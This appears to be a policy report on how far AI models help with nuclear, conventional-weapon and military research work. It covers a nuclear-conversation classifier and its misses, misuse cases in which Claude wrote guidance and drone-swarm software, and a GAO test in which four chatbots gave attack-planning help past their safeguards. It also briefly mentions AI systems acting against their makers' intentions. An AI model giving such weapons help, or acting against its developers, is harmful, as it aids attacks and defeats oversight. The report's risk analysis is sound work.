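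### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA specialists tested whether people could misuse the models, including to develop weapons.

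After a year of this work, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share outside the classified system. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, so the agency didn't have to reveal secrets or see customers' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

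Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations passed as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

About 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful for a 5.2% miss rate and no false alarms to give an overall accuracy of 96.2%. A set of 300 would therefore have contained only about 80 benign prompts. With no false alarms in a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

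Among real users, harmful conversations are much rarer than in the test, so even a low rate of false alarms could outnumber the real ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag 999 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. Anthropic did see false alarms once it used the classifier on real traffic, for instance when events in the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

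This is useful evidence about a safeguard, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the model would be without it. Anthropic's account includes no results from the NNSA's year of testing, so the public can't tell whether Claude ever gave the testers anything that would help a weapons programme. The figures also don't show how well the classifier would work against an expert who disguised a project as a series of ordinary engineering questions.

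### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk

OpenAI's first framework tracked all CBRN threats in a single category. The company removed nuclear and radiological weapons from that category in April 2025, saying that building a working nuclear weapon requires considerable, classified expertise and faces physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI also said that nobody could fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

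OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, not achievable with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but its reasons best fit the measurement criterion. The physical barriers are more relevant to whether AI could plausibly cause the harm.

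The decision was reasonable for a company, because setting a threshold it can't measure would achieve little. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also accepts it, on the grounds that biology is by far the biggest of the four threats. But a government shouldn't treat the omission as a finding that the risk is small.

OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear and radiological requests and tests whether they do. It also planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk, starting with nuclear weapons because they are more severe than radiological ones. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the categories may change again.

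### Help for a state that wants the bomb

The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a good reason to expect AI to give terrorists little help with nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for states, which can build plants to produce the material. A government starting a weapons programme may have plenty of engineers but few who have solved the particular problems involved. It could use AI to write control software, analyse test data or organise a large project without ever asking it how to make a bomb.

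AI would most likely help a state by saving it time. Suppose a state needs 24 months to produce its material and 18 months to design a weapon, and does both at once. Halving the design time would not produce a weapon any sooner, because the state would still have to wait for the material. If it already had the material, the same help would bring the weapon forward by nine months. AI could matter even more if it helped the state build and run the plant that produces the material faster. How much AI contributes therefore depends as much on a country's existing stocks and facilities as on the quality of the model.

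Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thinks AI won't help states build nuclear weapons that they couldn't build otherwise. According to Global Security Review, he argues that AI can't "magic up" fissile material and that there is no evidence language models can transfer the tacit knowledge needed to turn it into a weapon. His argument is persuasive about whether a state could build a weapon at all, but AI might still help a capable state build one sooner or with fewer specialists.

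*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) is more pessimistic, warning that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have relied partly on the industrial plant being hard to hide. Help with concealment could therefore matter even if it did not speed up a programme, because other governments would discover the work later and have less time to respond.

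The paper supports this with simulations in which AI quickly improves the tools available to proliferators while detection improves in steps. The simulations suggest that uncertainty about who is building a weapon could grow, but the rates of improvement are assumptions. AI can also help inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency could use it to compare satellite images and other data with states' declarations much faster than people can. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema also identifies data analysis and automation as the advances that are changing how weapons of mass destruction might spread, and both are as useful to inspectors as to proliferators.

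Interest in nuclear weapons is growing for reasons unrelated to AI. Semafor's *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (2026) reported in February that Poland's president wanted his country to pursue its own nuclear capability, and that China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. If more states try to build weapons, a given amount of uplift affects more programmes. (AI in the command systems of existing nuclear forces raises a separate danger, of escalation in a crisis.)

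The public evidence in this debate includes very little measurement and consists mainly of expert argument, simulations and the test results for one classifier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* notes how little systematic research there is. The argument that AI would help terrorists only slightly is still fairly strong, because it depends on the scarcity of fissile material rather than on tests of models. Nobody without access to classified information can yet say whether AI would save a capable state programme a few weeks or a few years.

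## Conventional weapons and attacks by individuals and armed groups

Conventional weapons are weapons other than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. They include firearms, explosives, armed drones and missiles, along with the software that aims and steers them. This category also covers physical attacks on infrastructure such as the electricity grid, which may do mainly economic harm. The attacker could be one person with a rifle or an armed group with its own rocket workshop. Guns, explosives and small drones are much easier to get than plutonium, so the difficulty of obtaining materials offers less protection here than it does against nuclear weapons.

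### Why most lists leave them out

Most lists of AI dangers omit conventional weapons, partly because most shootings and bombings kill far fewer than 50 people, the legal threshold for a catastrophe. Another reason is that much of the relevant information is already public, so a chatbot that repeats it adds little.

Small attacks can still add up. Suppose attackers make 300 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success kills ten people. If AI raised the success rate to 12%, 60 more people would die each year, although no single attack came near the legal threshold. The argument from public information is also weaker for some weapons than for others. Anyone can read a textbook on missile guidance, but turning its contents into software that works in flight usually takes trained engineers.

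Some members of Congress want the government to assess this category regularly. In November 2025 the House passed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to report annually on terrorist groups' use of generative AI, but the Senate had not voted on it by March 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Pfluger (2026), also wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The first danger he lists is cheap propaganda and recruitment material, which would mostly increase the number of attempted attacks rather than their chance of success.

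### Six cases of actual use

The best argument for including conventional weapons is that people are already using AI to work on them. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes six conventional-weapon cases as well as biological research. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the company's descriptions.

| Apparent user | What they wanted | What Claude seems to have replaced |
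|---|---|---|
| A weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance and control software for a rocket and two missile projects | Software engineers |
| Someone linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification, some software and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | Technical writers, reviewers and some programmers |
| Russian freelancers with ties to a university | Software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval | Programmers |
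| A Chinese military-industrial researcher | About 16 software modules for jamming radars and ranking air-defence targets | Programmers and analysts |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Civilian goods with military uses, despite European export controls | Clerks and, in part, a search engine |
| A Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Briefings on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Analysts and, in part, a search engine |

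The last two cases are the closest to a web search, but Claude also did much of the work that follows one. It drafted tender documents for the procurement manager and helped the intelligence writer assess which supplier had probably made a particular component. In the other four cases, Claude wrote or revised software, which a search engine can't do.

It is much harder to say whether Claude changed the outcome. Anthropic does not report that any of the six projects put a weapon into service. A Chinese defence manufacturer presumably has engineers who could have written the anti-torpedo proposal themselves, so Claude probably saved time. The Russian freelancers had loaded some of their code onto real circuit boards but had tested the swarm only in simulation. They also claimed to have Russian government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. The Chinese researcher's targeting software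 went through 12 versions, and its default scenario came to include 12 targets in Taiwan. This is strong evidence of the researcher's interests but doesn't show how well the software would work against real air defences.

Anthropic banned every account it could link to these projects and has since introduced classifiers to detect work on weapons and high-yield explosives. A ban ends a user's access to Claude, but the user keeps any code they already have. The Yemeni cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, and the Chinese researcher was already running another model on an internal network. The Yemen case is the only one of the six in which Anthropic mentions blocked requests, and some requests in that case still got through. Procurement is especially hard to police because each request for a price or a supplier looks ordinary.

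Most of these users were skilled people with access to hardware, and several worked for or near a state. The cases therefore provide good evidence about defence workers and small technical teams, but very little evidence about lone attackers with no training. They also don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic published only notable cases among those it detected. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and objected to "smears", according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

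The problem seems to be growing. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the models would not have been as good at improving the software on a drone or missile a year earlier.

### Chatbots and lone attackers

The most prominent evidence on attacks by individuals is a covert test by the GAO. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the agency found that Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT had each supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, and it judged the resulting plans "largely viable". The GAO released its report (GAO-27-108814) on 18 November 2026.

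The test did not measure whether an attack would succeed. The GAO said success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied, and for safety it did not test every instruction. The answers also contained factual errors. The GAO's investigators could consult experts, but a lone attacker might not notice a mistake until it ruined the plan.

The GAO's investigation did not measure uplift. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Each chatbot provided usable information in less than 12 hours, but nobody timed a similar team with only a search engine, so the chatbots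 could have been much faster or no faster.

Even the chatbots' contribution to the plans is uncertain, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has checked this result.

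The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* reports a similar test of three AI platforms. All three gave detailed answers about physical threats, but the information was probably available through ordinary research. The Center still considers it important that the public can now get highly specific information more easily. It may be right, because a chatbot can combine scattered facts and answer follow-up questions, so someone who would have given up searching on their own might continue.

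A controlled trial like RAND's early study of biological attack plans could test this. The researchers would have to keep the plans secret, but they could publish the difference in scores.

Real attacks are harder to learn from. If police recover an attacker's conversation with a chatbot, they can see what the attacker asked, but not what they would have found without it. If the chatbot only gave facts that any search would have returned, it probably just replaced the search. There would be stronger evidence that it changed the outcome if the attacker had failed repeatedly, asked the chatbot what was going wrong, and then succeeded by following its advice.

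Attackers who use chatbots also risk being caught, because the company can see the conversation and may report it. This protection worked poorly in the GAO's test, where one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. A late warning might still let police stop an attack that takes weeks to prepare.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said that the threat was "no longer theoretical". She plans an early hearing on AI risks when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January. The GAO's result is good evidence that the chatbots' safeguards could fail in spring 2026, which is a reason to improve them. But it doesn't establish how much more dangerous a chatbot makes an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reasonably argues that how much a chatbot's failure to refuse matters depends on the other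 defences behind it, most of which it considers unfinished.

### Finding a target

An attacker who wants to harm a particular person or unit has to find them first. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that, for many people, the effort needed to find them is a greater protection than secrecy. Data that could reveal their location is often online, but an analyst used to need many hours to search and combine it.

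In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to work out where outdoor photographs were taken without using a search tool. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed almost a quarter of 6,000 photographs within 1 km. The best human players of a similar game had a median error of 151 km, although they saw different images. In another test, models tried to locate the homes of 1,697 people from a week of their old Twitter posts. At least one of six models reliably came within 1 km for 8% of them, though Anthropic estimates that about a sixth of those successes were lucky guesses.

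These results are worrying for privacy but less useful for judging the risk of attacks. An error of 37 km is far too large for aiming a weapon, and Anthropic notes that the tests do not closely resemble finding someone on a battlefield in near-real time. Public data can still have military value once someone organises it. In a surveillance case from the same threat report, an Iran-linked user had Claude help compile open-source information on the positions of US naval forces into handbooks.

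### When an armed group gets guidance software

The Yemeni cell is the case that least fits the usual picture of low-tech terrorism. Its members were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a third missile with a hypersonic variant. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another reviewing it and a third doing research. They also test-fired the guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

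Anthropic's report does not say who the members of the cell were or link them to the Houthis, an armed movement aligned with Iran that controls most of northern Yemen, according to the Straits Times. Their identity would affect the assessment, because a movement that controls territory can test rockets and maintain workshops, so good software might be worth far more to it than to a few people in a rented garage.

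Software matters because it can improve accuracy, which reduces the amount of material an attacker needs. If each rocket independently has a 2% chance of hitting its target, a group must fire 114 to have a 90% chance of at least one hit. With a 40% chance per rocket, it needs only five. The group still has to build or acquire the rockets, but a stock that was once enough only for harassment might now be enough to destroy something important.

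Anthropic tested how well models can write this kind of software in a simulation with a drone and a vehicle on a road. Each model wrote code to steer the drone into the vehicle, received data from each flight, and revised the code before the next launch. The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle.

| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
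|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Each model made only five attempts at writing the code in each setting, with 12 launches per attempt. The gap between 80% and 70% is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5 is better than Mythos Preview, but the gap between the strongest models and Kimi K3 is too large to dismiss. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys.

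The models rank differently on different tasks. Opus 5 did best at steering the drone but was much worse than both Mythos models at locating photographs, with a median error of 181 km. Kimi K3 did far better at dropping a simulated payload. It landed the payload within five metres of a slowly moving target on 53% of flights, compared with 76% for Opus 5. A government that tested only one of these skills could misjudge how useful a model would be to an armed group.

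A simulation is much simpler than a battlefield, where a camera can shake or a cheap motor can fail. The cell's own rocket seems to have failed on its first known test, even with the help it received. But the models worked alone and without internet access, while a real team could correct the models' mistakes and look things up. Anthropic therefore calls the results a floor. It also acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly and that materials and manufacturing equipment will remain important constraints.

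Electronic defences still seem to help. When Anthropic blocked the simulated drone's satellite navigation, Opus 5's software brought it within five metres of the destination in only about a third of flights. Every model did poorly when a false signal led the drone slowly off course, and Kimi K3's software left it more than 100 metres from the destination under every kind of interference. A defender with good jamming equipment would have some protection for now, though many civilian sites have none.

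A group could also get guidance software without AI, by hiring engineers, adapting free autopilot software or asking a friendly state. But a state that supplies weapons can attach conditions or stop supplying them, and it loses some of that influence once the group can write its own software. Developers of closed models can ban users they catch seeking this help. If open-weight models match Opus 5, no company will be able to withdraw the help, and governments will have to rely more on controlling components and defending likely targets.

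Uplift trials could be fairly safe in this field. Researchers could ask small teams of amateur engineers to land a drone on a moving platform, some with an AI model's help and some without, and count how many succeed. The task is harmless and has civilian uses, but it requires some of the same skills as guiding a weapon. The trial would also show how much of the gain depends on having an engineer in the team.

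## Faster military research and development by states

Military research uplift is the speed-up that AI gives to a state's development of weapons and other military technology. A state with a defence industry already has the engineers that a small armed group lacks, so AI mainly saves it time. With enough uplift, a state could field a new weapon years before its rivals expected one.

Using AI for military research is easy to confuse with using it in battle or to speed up AI research. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study of Chinese AI for the think tank CNAS, writes that Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with targeting in Iran this year, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That may have made existing weapons more effective, but it didn't produce new ones. As for AI research, the Chinese developer MiniMax claimed in March that its M2.7 model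 handled 30% to 50% of the work of its own development. Such progress affects weapons only if someone later uses the better AI to develop them.

### From requirement to fielded weapon

A weapons programme starts with a statement of what the armed forces need and ends with units that know how to fight with the new weapon. The table divides this process into nine steps and gives rough judgements about what AI could shorten. In real programmes, these steps overlap, and a failed test often sends the work back to an earlier one.

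| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Studying threats, drafting specifications | Getting commanders and budget holders to agree |
| Design | Searching many options, suggesting materials | Making samples and choosing between them |
| Simulation | Running approximate models far faster | Checking the models against real measurements |
| Software | Writing, reviewing and correcting code | Proving that it works on real hardware |
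| Prototypes | Drawings, machine instructions, finding suppliers | Machining parts and waiting for deliveries |
| Tests | Planning tests and analysing the data | Access to ranges, rebuilding after failures |
| Production | Inspection and scheduling | Building plants, hiring workers, buying materials |
| Fielding | Manuals and maintenance plans | Delivering equipment and training crews |
| Doctrine | War games and first drafts | Exercises, and changing how officers think |

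The largest gains are probably in the first four rows. For design and simulation, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, reports that the AI weather model FourCastNet runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have achieved that until about 2045. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the physics simulations behind modern weapons. AI also helped researchers find nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, compared with an earlier rate of about 2,500 a year, and Generous and colleagues see uses for new materials in missiles, armour and stealth.

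Both figures probably overstate the benefit to a weapons programme. FourCastNet was trained on decades of weather records, and nobody has comparable data for a missile that has never flown. Most of the compounds have only been predicted, so researchers still have to make the promising ones and test them as armour.

AI helps less once the work moves into factories and onto test ranges. Remler reports that Chinese researchers have used image analysis to spot hairline cracks that human inspectors miss. That would help on a production line, but only after the line has been built. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing US warheads typically take a decade.

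### What the slow steps do to the total

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps limit the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the programme's time that AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a whole computation speeds up when one part runs faster.

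If AI made 40% of the work in a ten-year programme ten times faster, that work would take 0.4 years instead of four. The other six years of work would take as long as before, so the programme would take 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the programme would still take six years.

| Share AI can accelerate (p) | Years if that share is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
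|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With p at 40%, raising the acceleration, s, from 10 times to 100 times saves only a little over four months. Raising p from 40% to 60%, with s still at 10, saves almost two years. Forecasts about AI are mostly about s, so they leave out p, which often matters more.

The formula depends on accurate inputs, and p is harder to estimate than it looks because only steps that delay the finishing date count toward it. For example, a state that is still waiting for fissile material would not get a bomb sooner by designing it faster.

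AI can also shorten or lengthen the slow part of the programme. Suppose the six slow years include four year-long rounds of testing and repair. If better simulations catch enough faults to make two rounds unnecessary, the programme takes 4.4 years instead of 6.4. But if AI produces ten times as many plausible designs and each needs a test flight, the queue for the test range gets longer.

### The case for a sudden military lead

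People who expect AI to transform the military balance are mostly thinking of systems more capable than today's. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Mitre, a vice president at RAND, lists five problems it might cause:

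- **Wonder weapons:** a decisive new weapon appears suddenly and gives its first owner a large advantage.
- **Systemic shifts:** widespread use of AI changes the balance of power, for instance between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AI acts as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** an AI system acts independently, possibly against its makers' intentions.
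- **Instability:** the race for AGI raises tensions and could itself start a conflict.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are the two that depend most on what states' own laboratories achieve. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is the ability to find and exploit flaws in an enemy's networks so well that the victim can't strike back in kind. Such a weapon needs no factory and little time on a test range, so p could be close to 100%. The example is useful for assessing software, but much less so for missiles or submarines.

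*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, claims that a state with superintelligence could speed up military innovation as a whole, without having to bet on one weapon. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists this claim among predictions of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its owner can make it permanent. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves explosively.

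Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, ask readers to imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of its service life. The paper calls this "a century of military science occurring every decade". (Jason Pruet is also an author of the Los Alamos paper, so the two are not independent of each other.)

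This scenario is about the pace of science, and it is presented without any claim to know how likely it is. To deliver finished weapons ten times faster, AI would have to speed up steps that take at least 90% of the programme's time, even if it completed those steps instantly. For example, a navy that discovered a better way to detect submarines would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

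Generous and colleagues offer the best account of how AI might produce a breakthrough. Some military problems, such as codebreaking, have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. A team of six mathematicians might cost about a million dollars for each promising idea. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so it would be worth making even if it were three million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

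That calculation assumes that the attempts test different ideas. A thousand variations on the same mistaken idea are no better than one. The argument also assumes that more ideas are easy to check than really are. A proposed method of factoring large numbers is easy to check, because anyone can multiply the factors it produces. Generous and colleagues also count new methods of identifying undersea vehicles as easy to check. That may be true of software that analyses old recordings, but it is unlikely to be true of a new sensor, which someone has to test at sea.

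### What is known about China

*Red Lines* has the most detailed evidence of military adoption. It cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which analysed Chinese military purchasing. The analysis found that the military was making growing use of advanced AI systems, particularly from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that at least some units had begun to apply them to intelligence work. Of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, 70% were newer kinds of supplier that did not report being state-owned. Beihang University, an important research partner of the armed forces, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions.

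The contracts and patents are good evidence that the Chinese military wants these systems and is buying them. They are much weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its research. Intelligence analysis and swarm control are operational uses of AI, and neither a contract nor a patent shows whether anyone finished a weapon sooner.

Remler's evidence on research suggests modest gains so far. He finds that Chinese scientists have mostly used AI for labour-saving tasks, such as labelling data and automating peer review. An AI system for running telescopes, released in November 2025, used a DeepSeek model that was almost a year old, which he takes as a sign that scientists are slow to adopt the newest tools. One telescope project is weak evidence for that, but his overall account is plausible. China's leadership is clearly ambitious, as Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI should speed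 up breakthroughs "in every field".

Anthropic's threat report, published three months after *Red Lines*, adds more direct evidence from a Chinese anti-torpedo project, which is weapons development. But nobody outside it knows how much time Claude saved, or whether the paperwork was delaying the project.

Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the public record. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that other countries would hide such a breakthrough. They are right, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence about whether one has happened.

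### Can simulation replace testing?

The need for physical testing is the most serious obstacle to the strong case. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival in a single strike. He points out that the attacker could never test such a plan in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and keep its systems off networks.

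He writes about nuclear deterrence, but his point about testing also applies to other weapons. A state can test a new missile on its own range, but not against another country's real air defences, which may change before the war. It can therefore finish a weapons programme on time and still be unsure whether the weapon works.

AI might make simulations good enough to replace many of the tests. Anthropic's drone trial offers a small example. Claude Opus 5, the best model at steering the drone, wrote its own simple physics model and tried out its software there before using up a launch. No other model did this, and Anthropic thinks it is part of the reason Opus 5 wasted fewer attempts. But the "real" drone was also a simulation, and much easier to imitate than an aircraft in bad weather. Anthropic says that nothing replaces hardware tests for engineering that must work on a battlefield.

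States can choose weapons that need less testing. A submarine that fails can lose a navy years of work, whereas a cheap drone that fails can fly again with new software two days later. Suppose a new version of a drone takes 12 months to develop, and AI makes 70% of that work ten times faster. Each version then takes about four and a half months, so the state can develop 27 versions in ten years instead of 10. Faster research may therefore push states towards cheap weapons that depend mainly on software.

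### Slow armed forces

An invention is of little use to a military that can't adopt it. Mitre makes this point, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose work on past military innovations suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that a state can make a breakthrough and still fall behind if it fails to put it to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it.

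However, some of the evidence for slow adoption concerns AI used in battle. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. Remler adds that large models need too much energy for the computers on board most weapons. Neither problem would delay a missile that engineers designed with AI in an office, because the missile itself might contain no AI.

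How quickly laboratories and arms manufacturers adopt AI matters more for research uplift. Generous and colleagues say that American defence researchers are largely unable to use the most powerful models for many important tasks, because they lack suitable computers and the government buys slowly. They contrast this with the tight integration between Chinese AI companies and the military. Remler describes the same Chinese policy but says that practical obstacles slow adoption there too. American analysts may be tempted to compare the actual performance of their own bureaucracy with a rival's official plans.

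Ukraine is the usual counterexample to the claim that armed forces adopt technology slowly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the war has cut development cycles for AI-enabled weapons from years to months. This shows that armed forces can adopt technology quickly when their survival depends on it. It is weaker evidence that AI itself speeds up development, since the pressure came from the war. It is also weaker evidence about large peacetime programmes, since systems such as submarines can't be tested in combat every week.

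The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Pruet and colleagues, suggest that AI could even slow science down, because a model that makes good predictions from a wrong theory lets researchers keep the theory for longer. This seems a real danger for basic science, but less of one for weapons engineers, who often need only a good enough prediction and discover a bad one when the test fails. On the whole, Pruet and colleagues take the opposite view to Kapoor and Narayanan, but they concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

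### Secret data

Commercial models learn mostly from public text, while the records of real weapons tests are in classified archives. A model's training data may therefore cover the textbook physics of a torpedo but not why recent designs failed.

Keeping weapons test data secret protects against outsiders better than it does against the state that owns the data. That state can run a model on its own closed network and give it decades of test reports. Open-weight models make this easy because no company has to agree. States with a long history of weapons testing could therefore gain much more from AI than newcomers using the same model.

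Secrecy also protects facts about nature less reliably than it protects plans. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, a way of sending coded messages without first exchanging a secret key. British intelligence discovered it and kept it secret, but researchers outside government discovered it independently a few years later. A capable enough AI system might rediscover other technical secrets, with no theft for counter-intelligence officers to detect. Pruet and colleagues call it an open question whether AI can make such discoveries.

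### If rivals speed up too

Faster research gives a state a military advantage only if its rivals don't keep pace. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. A decisive advantage would require a single development that changes the balance at once, more like the first nuclear weapon.

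A lead of several months in AI is hardly decisive for slow weapons programmes. Remler estimates that Chinese AI has been 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier over the past two years. Suppose two states start the same programme on the same day. Both get an AI system that makes part of the work ten times faster, but one gets it six months earlier. That state finishes at most about five and a half months ahead, a small difference for a weapon that will be in service for thirty years.

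There are two good arguments that a short lead in AI could still be decisive. A lead of months could be enough with a cyber weapon, because its owner can use it as soon as it works. The lead might also grow if the leading AI system speeds up AI research, so that by the time the follower has a comparable system, the leader has already replaced it. Evidence from weapons programmes can't settle whether that will happen, because it is a question about AI research.

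States with equally capable AI can also gain different amounts from it. For example, two rivals might each have a programme that would take ten years without AI, and use the same model, which speeds up suitable work tenfold. If one has spare factories and test ranges that let AI accelerate 60% of its programme, while the other can accelerate only 40%, the first would finish in 4.6 years and the second in 6.4. A better model alone would not let the second catch up, because the work that AI can't accelerate would still take it six years.

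Some dangers increase even if two rivals stay level. For example, a smaller neighbour without an arms industry is more exposed when both rivals have better missiles. Remler argues on similar grounds that Washington should judge Chinese AI by what it can do instead of concentrating on how far behind it is. This is persuasive for hacking, where a new Chinese attack tool is dangerous however good the American one is. But for a weapon whose effect depends on the other side's defences, an assessor needs to measure both absolute and relative capability.

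### Why an uplift trial doesn't fit

The trials used for biological weapons test whether AI makes people more likely to succeed, but a large state will probably succeed anyway. If its chance of eventually building a missile is 95% with or without AI, measured uplift is zero, even if AI saves four years. One solution is to measure the chance of success by a deadline. AI might raise the chance of fielding the missile within seven years from 10% to 70%, which would count as uplift.

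Novices are also the wrong participants for testing how much AI helps a state, because a state already has most of the resources it needs. The test has to show whether the model supplies any of the specific resources the state lacks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. This comparison is hard to make for states, because no trial can randomly assign them to use AI and a weapons programme may involve thousands of people.

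No public evaluation seems to measure how much AI speeds up a state's weapons development. Anthropic's tests of AI models on guidance software come closest, but they don't measure uplift. The company suggests that states short of engineers or analysts could gain from such models.

A government could do better with timed engineering tasks. It would recruit engineers with security clearances, give them realistic problems, and randomly assign some of them to work with AI. It would then measure how long each engineer takes to produce a design that passes an independent review, including time spent correcting the model's mistakes. Problems from finished secret programmes would be ideal, because the reviewers would know what worked and the answers would not be in the model's training data.

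Trials that measure time need far fewer people than trials that count successes. With the error rates used for the earlier uplift trials, the number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 17.2 × σ² / (ln r)²

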